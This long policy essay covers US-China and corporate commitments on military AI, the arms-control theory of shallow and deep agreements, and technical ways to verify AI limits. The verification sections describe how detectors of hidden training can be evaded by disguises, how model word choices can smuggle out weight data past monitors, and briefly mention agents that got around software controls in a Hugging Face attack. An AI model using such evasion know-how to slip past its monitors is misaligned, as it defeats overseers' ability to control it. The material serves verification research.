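Anthropic, an early and willing military supplier, tried to limit how its own government used its AI model, Claude. In July 2025 it won a contract with the Department of Defense, and Claude became the first leading AI model cleared for the department's classified networks. The contract barred the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans inside the United States or from building it into fully autonomous weapons.

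When the two sides negotiated a renewal in early 2026, the department asked Anthropic to drop both restrictions, and Anthropic refused. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts what followed. On February 27 the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, estimating that the restriction would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

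On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their models on its classified networks for lawful operational use. The "lawful" standard had replaced Anthropic's restrictions. It leaves the limits on military AI to American law, which the government can change and largely interprets for itself.

The Fudan commentary treats the restrictions as part of Anthropic's brand, useful to a company about to sell shares. They may well have helped its image, but Anthropic also lost a very large customer because of them. No other promise about AI has led to as large a loss for the party that made it. Amodei returned to the White House in September to sign the accord, but its four layers deal with safety controls and do not address military uses.

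The dispute also helps explain what Washington may have meant in Shenzhen. In February the government punished a company for refusing to let its model run fully autonomous weapons. In November, by Bessent's account, the president agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions. The two positions are compatible if "major" excludes the kind of drone strike that both sides in Ukraine carry out every day, or if the Pentagon objected to a private company setting the limit rather than to the limit itself. A government can interpret and withdraw its own promise, but a supplier's contract terms let someone else decide.

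### Almost nothing on what anyone may build

Rival governments have not agreed to cap computing power, ban any kind of AI model or give notice of training runs. The nearest thing to such an agreement is a set of safety commitments that sixteen AI developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, published at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, in extreme cases, they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

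Anthropic went further in June 2026, proposing that leading laboratories in several countries slow or pause the training of their most advanced models together if each could verify what the others were doing. The Fudan commentary found little response from governments or competitors. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would slow down on their own, according to ABC News, but neither decision constrains Chinese companies. Trump said that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins".

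The United States does limit China's AI capability, but through export controls that it imposes without China's agreement. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction between this and the understanding on human control, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". His remark is a good explanation of why the understanding was possible, since it dealt with the part of military AI in which neither government thought it was giving up a lead.

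A joint declaration on nuclear weapons, made in the same city, followed the same pattern. In it, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. They announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. Trump has wanted such talks since his first term, but China has always refused because its arsenal is much smaller. Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply.

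### Is a promise worth much if it is easy to keep?

In the 1990s some scholars of international law concluded that governments seemed to need help complying with treaties more than they needed punishment, because most countries comply with most treaties even though penalties are rare. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that countries may comply because most treaties ask them to do little more than they would have done anyway.

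They called the missing quantity depth, meaning how far an agreement makes a country depart from what it would have done otherwise. One of their examples was the missile agreements of the 1970s, which the superpowers largely obeyed while their warhead stocks kept growing. The deeper an agreement is, the more a country can gain by cheating, and the stronger the threat of punishment has to be.

A stripped-down calculation shows why. Let *b* be what a country gains each year from its rival's restraint, and *c* what its own restraint costs it. While both comply, each is better off by *b* − *c*. A cheater saves *c* a year for the *T* years until its rival notices. The rival then drops its own restraint for *P* years, and neither country gains anything in that time. Cheating is a bad idea only if

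(*b* − *c*) × *P* > *c* × *T*

If a state loses nothing by restraining itself, *c* is zero and the condition always holds, without inspectors or threats. Now suppose a state gains 10 a year from its rival's restraint and loses 8 a year from its own. If the rival notices cheating after one year, the punishment must last more than four years to deter it. If the rival takes three years to notice, the punishment must last more than twelve. A limit that requires sacrifice therefore depends on quick detection.

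Most of what governments and companies have promised about AI is near the costless end.

| Commitment | Who made it | Binding or checked? | What anyone had to stop doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Parties to the weapons convention, including the United States, China and Russia | Neither | Nothing |
| Political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 governments, without China and Russia | Neither | Nothing specific, though some may have to test more |
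| Statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | United States and China | Neither | Nothing that either was known to be doing |
| Incident channel, 2026 | United States and China | Neither, so far | Nothing, though each may have to admit to accidents |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Neither | Nothing known |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six American companies | Not legally binding; outside auditors | Nothing specific, though some must add audits and a board committee |
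| Anthropic's two limits, 2025 | Anthropic and the Pentagon | Binding by contract; hard to check on classified networks | The Pentagon had to do without Claude for two uses |

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon is the only row in the table in which a powerful party gave up an option that it later wanted, and the arrangement lasted less than a year. This is one case, between a government and its supplier, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Downs and his colleagues would still expect this outcome, because the Pentagon had several ways to punish Anthropic, which had no way to punish the Pentagon.

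Both navies changed their conduct under the 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, and each could retaliate at the next encounter if the other broke it. No promise about AI has yet produced a comparable change that outsiders can identify.

In some respects the test understates the value of these promises. It compares an agreement with what countries would have done without it, including later. Nobody is known to have handed a nuclear launch decision to an AI model, so the Lima statement changed nothing in 2024. It could matter in 2035, if a general proposes doing so and an adviser can object that the country has promised not to. But keeping the promise would then mean giving up something the general wants, and there are no inspectors or penalties to enforce it. The country's only reasons to keep it would be its reputation or the fear that the other side would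 follow.

The incident channel is also a bigger commitment than it looks. Governments gave up almost nothing to set it up, but using it could hurt them considerably, because a government that reports a runaway model reveals a weakness in one of its leading companies and invites its rival to blame it for the damage. The first serious accident will therefore reveal more about the agreement than the signing did.

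### Whether shallow agreements grow deeper

Supporters of these small steps answer that nobody starts with a deep agreement. Rivals first need officials who know each other, a shared vocabulary and some experience of having promises kept, and a small agreement is a way to get them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, take this view of the incident line in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The essay's full title adds that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Analysts who spoke to ABC News thought that large-scale cooperation was unlikely soon, because both governments see AI as central to their competition, but that modest steps could lead further.

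In arms control, rules about conduct have led to limits on weapons. In 1975 the two Cold War blocs promised in Helsinki to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops, which required little of them. In Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. In 1990 they signed a treaty that capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft each side could keep in Europe. Many of the same diplomats worked on both the conduct rules and the treaty. This took longer with poison gas. The 1925 protocol banned only its use, and governments did not agree to destroy their stocks under inspection until 1993.

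But the order of events does not prove that the early agreements caused the later ones. The Soviet Union accepted inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and wanted to spend less on its army, and he might have accepted them without Helsinki. Downs returned to the question in 2000 with Barsoom and Kyle Danish, in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*, and found little evidence that treaties which start out broad and shallow become deeper than others. People remember Helsinki because stronger agreements followed it, but many modest agreements stayed modest, including the one that set up the maritime talks between Washington and Beijing in 1998.

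A working channel probably lets two governments move quickly once they want to. The naval talks went quickly after Moscow agreed to them, partly because both delegations already knew what the problem was. For a similar head start on AI, the September channel would need people assigned to it and some agreement on what to report. The planned memorandum between the two armed forces would help more, because commanders, not treasury officials, would have to keep any promise about military AI.

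Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish the Shenzhen understanding there, in the same words in English and Chinese, without giving anything up. If they cannot do that, there is little reason to expect them to agree on something harder.

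## Can compliance be checked?

Even if Trump and Xi published the Shenzhen understanding in matching English and Chinese texts, each government would still need a way to check whether the other was complying. States can monitor each other without permission, using satellites, spies and radar. They can also agree to admit inspectors, who usually learn more, including things the host would rather keep secret.

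### What an inspection gives away

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating only partly explains why they seldom do, since a state that wants to prove its honesty can open its territory to the other side. But the same access helps an enemy. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where the radar stands and how many guards are on duty. Sometimes no arrangement reveals enough to catch cheating without also exposing weaknesses.

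Their model makes the first half of this precise. Suppose a state has promised not to build a weapon but could try in secret. Each attempt costs it *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other side notices it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the most that the agreement can offer the state for behaving, and *G* what it would gain from having the weapon. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the agreement can hold only if

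[*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The left side is what the cheater risks losing, because the deal ends if someone catches it or if the finished weapon comes to light. The right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and a cost of 1, the deal is worth 10 and the weapon is worth 50. To deter cheating, the other side needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting each attempt. If the weapon is worth 100, it needs nearly nine in ten. Above 110, even certain detection is not enough. People who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage are in effect saying that *G* is enormous, so they need either near-perfect checking or a much more valuable deal.

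Raising *τ* usually means letting inspectors see more. If they see enough to make an attack more likely to succeed, the inspecting state may prefer attacking to keeping the agreement.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive United Nations inspections. Coe and Vaynman conclude that it did so to protect the regime, which believed that Washington would use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence did reportedly penetrate the inspection agency. The inspections never convinced Washington that Iraq had given up its weapons programs, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Britain had a different reason to refuse inspections of its land and air forces in the early 1930s. Its stocks of war material were so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and if inspectors had revealed this, France might have stopped believing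 British promises to defend it.

### Four agreements from the inspector's side

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many of these missiles were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not keep track of them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself, because they would have given Soviet officers free access to American defense plants.

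The final treaty was more modest. Each side declared its missiles, and inspectors watched their destruction. American inspectors also permanently monitored one Soviet factory, in Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made permitted long-range missiles. A sensor at the exit could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Federation of American Scientists counts 452 American inspections in addition to the monitoring at Votkinsk.

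The inspections ended on June 1, 2001, but the ban continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned possession, but it provided for no inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons program, partly under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist from the program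 defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

Inspections might not have found a hidden biological weapons program, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccine or anthrax. UN inspectors in Iraq had far more access than any treaty would give, and they still needed four years to get the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. Daley adds that negotiations on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention also failed for ordinary political reasons, including fears for commercial secrets and disputes over export controls.

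Under the Stockholm rules of 1986, which limited conduct, 35 governments promised to announce large military exercises in Europe 42 days ahead. Any government that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the host had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours. They could look from the ground and the air for up to 48 hours, but had no right to enter sensitive sites or climb into vehicles. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987. They could count the tanks without seeing inside them, which was enough because the rule concerned the size of the exercise.

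In the last case, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised in January 1994 that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim long-range nuclear missiles at each other day to day. The American military gave its missiles targets in the open ocean. Targets are stored in a computer, so a missile aimed at the ocean looks the same as one aimed at a city, whether seen from a satellite or from the edge of its silo. The two governments arranged no inspections, and outsiders have never had a way to tell whether either side kept its word.

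| Agreement | What it limited | What an outsider could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Possession | Very little; weapons work resembles medical work | The Soviet Union broke it in secret for about two decades |
| Stockholm rules, 1986 | Conduct | Troops and tanks in the field | Inspections began within a year and became routine |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Possession | Missiles, launchers and the gate of a factory | Both sides destroyed their declared missiles under inspection |
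| Missile-aiming pledge, 1994 | Conduct | Nothing | Unknown |

Limits on what states could own and limits on what they could do each include one case that inspectors could check and one that they could not. Whether compliance could be checked made more difference than which kind of limit it was.

Four cases are few, but nuclear testing offers a cleaner comparison because the activity was the same and only how easily others could detect it varied. In early 1963 Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a full ban would have required some inspections. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water,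 which others could detect from a distance, but not underground tests.

Between the world wars, limits on possession were also easier to agree on when compliance was easier to check. The great powers capped their battleships without any inspections, since a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They failed to cap aircraft or armies, partly because an airliner factory could switch to making bombers.

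Technology affects how much a government must reveal to prove its compliance, but the government decides whether to reveal it. Soviet missiles became easier to check when Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken its defenses. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book argues, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that domestic upheaval such as a change of leader can make arms control possible.

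### AI in the dead zone

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies to find out which ones states manage to control. They asked how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, inspection is riskier because inspectors see so much else. Technologies with both problems fall into a "dead zone", where agreements almost never emerge.

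By the late 1970s, anti-satellite weapons were hard to distinguish from civilian spacecraft. Soviet negotiators kept asking the United States to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon, since a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. American officials insisted that the shuttle was harmless but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. Civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart in a nuclear plant, which can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, so most governments can let inspectors into a plant without revealing anything about the rest of their armed forces.

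Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone for arms control, because the evidence of a model's purpose lies in software that neither a bank nor an army would show to a rival. They suggest that governments manage behavior rather than capabilities, since others can observe the effects of an action. Under this approach, nobody can respond until after the damage, which is acceptable for a near collision between drones but far too late for a stolen model or an accidental nuclear launch.

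Daley thinks AI also worsens the trade-off. A state could use AI to spot a forbidden training run in monitoring data, and it could use the same tools to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Five years later, someone with a better model might extract new secrets from the old data. He wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country confirm what data left the building. The Votkinsk sensor did roughly that for missiles, and most of the methods researchers have proposed for AI try to do it for computers.

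### Autonomy: did a person decide?

Suppose two governments agree that a person must approve every strike by an armed drone. An outsider who sees a drone fire can't tell whether an operator approved the strike, which is the problem Shugart described at sea. A radio link between the drone and its base is weak evidence of approval, because operators also use it to watch video. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that one weapon may switch between human-approved and autonomous operation depending on the mission, so "human in the loop" describes the weapon's current setting.

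An inspector who examined a weapon's software could better judge whether it complied, but Lamberth and Scharre note that a state could change the software after the inspectors left, far faster than it could build another missile. They consider two remedies. Inspectors could leave a device on the weapon that reports any change to its code, or the manufacturer could fix the agreed code permanently in the hardware. With the first, if an army installed a harmless improvement just before a conflict, the device would report it and the army's rival might assume the worst. The second would prevent the army from repairing its own software, which few commanders would accept.

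Governments could instead limit something visible. If they feared swarms of small drones that choose their own targets, they could ban all small armed drones, including the ones that people steer. The INF Treaty took a similar approach, covering missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones because the missile was easier to identify than its warhead. However, such a rule would no longer be a limit on autonomy, and it would take away weapons that both sides in Ukraine depend on.

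Records could help more with AI agents in offices, laboratories and power companies, where each action already passes through a computer. The operator would log the time, the action and the approver's name for every approval, then send the inspector a hash of each entry, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. If anyone later changed an entry, its hash would change too. The inspector would learn nothing from the hashes alone but could later demand a few of the entries and check them against their hashes.

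Attestation would add evidence about the software itself. Some chips can produce a signed statement of which program they are running, using a secret key built in by the manufacturer. An inspector could use this statement to confirm that the program included the agreed approval step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related check on which model produced an answer. The provider records some of the numbers that pass between blocks of the model's layers, and the customer recomputes a chosen block inside a protected area of a processor. If the provider has substituted another model, the numbers will not match.

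Rivals may not trust the chips. An American company designs most of the leading ones, and a Chinese inspector would be relying on that company's key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to detect tampering in chip design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

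Even perfect records show only that someone pressed a button. If one person approved 500 actions in an hour, they spent an average of about seven seconds on each, and an inspector could fairly doubt that this was human control. An agreement could cap the number of approvals per person per hour, which could be checked in the log. But a log covers only the system that keeps it. To know that no second system is acting without approval, an inspector would have to account for every computer that could run one. No government would allow this for nuclear command, and a rival would have to rely on intelligence and informers, much as with the 1994 pledge.

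### Deployment mode: what are the computers doing?

A data center is easy to find because it has a large building, a heavy power supply and a great deal of cooling equipment. It is harder to tell what its chips are doing, but the electric current they draw offers some evidence. A chip training a model repeats a cycle that ends with an update to the weights, while a chip answering users processes each question in a burst of calculation and then generates the reply at a pace that depends mostly on its memory. Each pattern leaves a trace in the current that an inspector can measure from outside the chip.

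Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200, a common AI chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from answering, and both from ordinary computing, with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. They also tried four ways of disguising training. For three of the four, a version of the software that had been given examples of other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the training.

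This approach requires learning what forbidden work looks like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses an alternative in which the inspector records only the permitted work and treats anything different as suspicious. Kimpson built and tested it that November (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). He clamped a current probe to the power cable of an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The permitted activities were reading questions, writing replies and standing idle. He gave the detector no examples of training.

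The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had mixed into ordinary work, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

Kimpson's results also suggest how inspectors would have to work:

- They must watch the recording of permitted work themselves, to make sure that nothing else is running while they make it.
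- They must record over several days. A reference from a few minutes of one session later flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.
- They must include every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle.
- They must test the monitor with known training from time to time, because a faulty monitor can be as quiet as a good one. One badly calibrated version flagged only 0.17 percent of undisguised training.

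With a failure like the endless idle alarm, the inspector at least knows that something is wrong. Failures that give no sign are more dangerous, and a test with ordinary training would miss some of them, so the test cases need to resemble permitted work closely.

Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. A leading model has many thousands of times more. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and react only when thousands of chips raised one together, as should happen during a large training run, but the experiment didn't test this.

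In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) consider metering the power of a whole site. Chips that train one model work in step, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm that software can try to detect. The researchers had no power records from a real data center and tested the idea on simulated ones.

These methods distinguish training from use, or declared work from undeclared work, but a limit on deployment mode often concerns something else, such as who is asking the questions. A chip draws much the same current whether it is helping a chemist or a general. To check such a limit, inspectors need the questions and answers, or at least a sample of them.

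Hashes could let inspectors check a random sample of records. The operator would give the inspector a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every input and output. The inspector would choose some at random, and the operator would send the originals to a sealed facility, where computers would rerun the model and compare the results. The chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the share of records that are false and *k* is the number checked, regardless of the total number of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

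Sampling is much less likely to catch rare breaches. If only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding a false record, and a 96 percent chance would take about 3.2 million checks. Sampling could therefore expose a company that was secretly selling a research-only model to the public, but it would probably miss an army that consulted the model once in the week before a war.

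### Connectivity: lines an inspector can count

Because the cables that carry data out of a building are physical objects, an inspector can find them, count them, seal the ones that nobody should use, and put a meter on the rest. This is close to the arrangement at Votkinsk, where inspectors watched the gate and stayed out of the factory.

A meter on data leaving the building is useful because the weights of a leading model are large. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit per second and 93 days at one megabit per second. The same caps also limit ordinary work. Assuming four kilobytes per text reply, they allow about 31,000 replies per second at the higher speed and 31 at the lower.

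| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Text replies per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 2.7 billion |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 270 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 2.7 million |
| 1 gigabyte per day | 1,000 days | 250,000 |

A research site with a few thousand staff could work comfortably under the one-megabit cap. Thieves using the whole line would need three months to copy the weights, which would give the inspector time to notice that the traffic never stopped. A public service that sent a billion replies a day would need about 370 megabits per second, and at that rate thieves could copy the weights in six hours. Rate caps therefore suit models that a small group uses, which are also the models that governments would most want to keep from spreading.

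For a busy public service, the inspector would have to check what the traffic contains. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for this that would sit on every line between the data center and the outside world. It would hash the contents, overwrite the parts of each packet where someone could hide a message, and release the packets on a fixed schedule so their timing carried no information. Only the hashes would go to the inspector. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, would let each side watch the other's equipment without touching it, so neither would have to trust a processor the other had supplied.

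Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. The largest remaining gap they identify is that a model has some freedom in choosing each word, and someone who controlled the choices could use them to carry information. An inspector who reruns the answers has to allow some variation, because computers differ slightly in how they round numbers. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips running at full capacity and an operator who controls every reply, about 40 megabits per second could leave unnoticed, enough to move a terabyte in under three days.

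The figure of 40 megabits already assumes a good check. It relies on the method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how likely it is that the declared model honestly produced each word. The method reduced the amount of information that could be hidden in one open-weight model's output more than 200-fold. A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), uses a statistical test that an inspector can check at any time without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. Exactly repeatable computation would remove most of the remaining capacity for hidden information, and in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software intended to provide it with little loss of speed.

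A rate cap does not make an agent harmless, because a message of a few kilobytes is enough to shut down a power station. An agreement would also need a list of places the system may contact, which a gateway can check traffic against. Inspectors would need regular access to the building to look for radio transmitters and other connections that bypass the gateway.

Physical separation is much easier to verify than software controls like those the agents in the Hugging Face attack got around, because an inspector can confirm that a cable is missing more easily than that a setting will hold.

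### Is a limit on training easier to check?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 article that proposed a joint slowdown, acknowledged that one would be hard to verify. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", it said, and whoever continued in secret could inherit the lead. It distinguished detecting a forbidden run from the higher standard of verifying that none is under way, and said AI made even detection unusually difficult. It cited the INF Treaty as proof that verification can work, but added that such systems took decades to build.

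In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) considers even this too hopeful. He notes that the article never mentions China. He argues that any pause would also need physical checks throughout the chip industry, which depends on a few companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan.

Daley calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event, which is compatible with Anthropic's view. A run on 100,000 chips needs more than a hundred megawatts of power, and a satellite can find the building. Unlike a silo, the building has many lawful purposes, so an inspector who knows where it is must still work out whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. A limit on deployment mode raises the same question. Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp were working on both problems.

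The main difference is that undeclared deployment is harder to detect than undeclared training. Training a leading model takes so many chips for so long that intelligence agencies have something to look for. Running one takes far fewer chips. Eight H200 chips, which fit in one server, can hold a terabyte of weights in memory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts groups of chips this small, so the server could legally sit in an office. It could serve only a few users, but that would be enough for some of the uses people fear most.

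A training cap is easier to check than a rule on how people use a model that already exists in many copies. It is harder to check than a rule on how drones behave at sea, and probably harder than a rule on the cables leaving a known building.

Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful about training because, where no reliable sensor exists, governments can send more people into the data centers to read the logs and interview the staff. Inspectors can fill that gap, but they bring back the trade-off, since they see more than a current probe does. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining six largely independent layers of checks, so that a failure in one need not defeat the others. The layers include security features in the chips, devices attached to the chips, interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

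| Method | What it could check | State of testing by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe on a chip | Training, or any undeclared work | Built and tested on single chips by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson |
| Power meter for a whole site | Large training runs | Simulated data only |
| Rerunning a sample of answers | Whether the declared model produced them; hidden data in the text | Tested on open-weight models, but not between rival states |
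| Gateway on outgoing lines | Everything that leaves, without showing the contents | Designed, not built |
| Meters and seals on cables | Data rates and the number of connections | Ordinary equipment, but no AI agreement uses it |
| Approval logs with hashes | Whether the approval step was on | Familiar techniques; they cannot show that a person weighed the decision |
| Inspectors on site | Most of the above, at a high cost in secrecy | Long experience with missiles and nuclear material, none with AI under a treaty |

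### Building the tools before the agreement

Governments can test ways to check limits before they agree on them. Daley describes the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing seismic methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. By the time political leaders were ready to ban underground tests, they had instruments that scientists from both blocs understood. He suggests a quicker version for AI, in which agencies, laboratories, chipmakers and cloud companies test what each verification method detects, what confidential information it exposes and how soon it gives warning.

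Most of the current work comes from small groups of researchers, several of them in training programs for newcomers to AI safety. They have tested detectors mainly on disguises they thought of themselves. A state with a large budget would be a much harder opponent, as Kimpson acknowledges. Even the outside evaluators Amodei wants inside American companies would be checking firms that had invited them.

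Better tools would also not settle what should happen after an alarm. Kimpson compares an alarm from his detector to an anomaly in the inspection of civilian nuclear plants. The alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, perhaps by mistake, and the inspectors then ask the operator for an explanation. The agreement has to specify how quickly the operator must answer and what happens if the explanation is inadequate.

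An August 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violations even when it knows about them, because officials want to protect the process. The INF Treaty fits that argument fairly well, since the United States took five years to go from accusing Russia of cheating to leaving the treaty. Russia could not do much with one new type of cruise missile in that time, but an AI developer with a forbidden model could train several successors. The draft treaty on training and Daley's proposal for advance warning both try to settle the consequences of a violation beforehand, so that governments would not have to start arguing about them once they suspect one.

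## Do such limits hold in a crisis? The dispute over nuclear alert levels

Agreeing on penalties in advance helps only if there is still time to apply them once a violation begins. A government can break a promise to keep its missiles off alert, or to keep a person in charge of its AI agents. Some promises can be undone in minutes, while others would take months. Nuclear strategists have argued about this difference since the 1990s, because the United States and Russia keep many of their missiles ready to fire within minutes of an order.

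### A research rocket off Norway

On January 25, 1995, radar crews in northern Russia detected an American research rocket launched from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian authorities about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people. The crews alerted their superiors because a single missile from an American submarine in those waters could have dropped eight nuclear warheads on Moscow within 15 minutes. President Boris Yeltsin conferred with his advisers by telephone while holding the electronic case that could order a nuclear launch, which Russian officials had never before activated in an emergency. When the rocket dropped its spent stages, it looked for a time like several missiles. After about eight minutes, senior officers worked out that it was heading out to sea.

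Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, used the alarm to argue that both countries should make their missiles slower to launch. Missiles in silos cannot move, so an enemy who strikes first might destroy most of them. Both countries therefore kept the option of "launch on warning", which means firing after radar or satellites report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Russia's procedures left less than 15 minutes to detect the attack, decide and send the order. Its generals had particular reasons to hurry. Only two of their 26 missile submarines were usually at sea, and they seemed to fear that only a few dozen missiles would survive an American attack. Two thirds of their modern warning radars were not working.

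American presidents have little more time. A commission that included General James Cartwright, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, estimated that a president might get a 30-second briefing and at most 12 minutes to decide (quoted in Kristensen and McKinzie, *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a 2012 study for the UN's disarmament research institute). The United States has had false alarms too. On November 9, 1979, missile crews on the Great Plains received warning of a massive Soviet attack because someone had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a warning computer (Forden and colleagues, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

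Nobody outside the Kremlin knows how close the 1995 alarm came to disaster. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Karas (2001) thought a rapid nuclear response unlikely because Russia had no reason that January to expect an attack. He considered a false alarm during a crisis far more dangerous. In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a paper from another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, Bailey and Barish (1998) note that some observers saw the system working as it should, with the radars detecting a launch and the leadership preparing in case it was an attack. The outcome could reflect good safeguards or luck, and there have been too few alarms to tell which.

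### Ways to slow a launch

Blair and his colleagues wanted the United States to de-alert first. It would disable about 500 Minuteman III missiles in their silos, put the warheads of its 50 larger MX missiles into storage, and keep its submarines at least 24 hours from being able to fire. Russian inspectors could check some of this under an existing treaty. Russia would then remove warheads from 46 missiles and 15 submarines, disable other silo missiles, and alter its truck-mounted launchers so that readying them took at least a few hours. The United States would still have up to 576 warheads on six submarines at sea, which Russia could not find.

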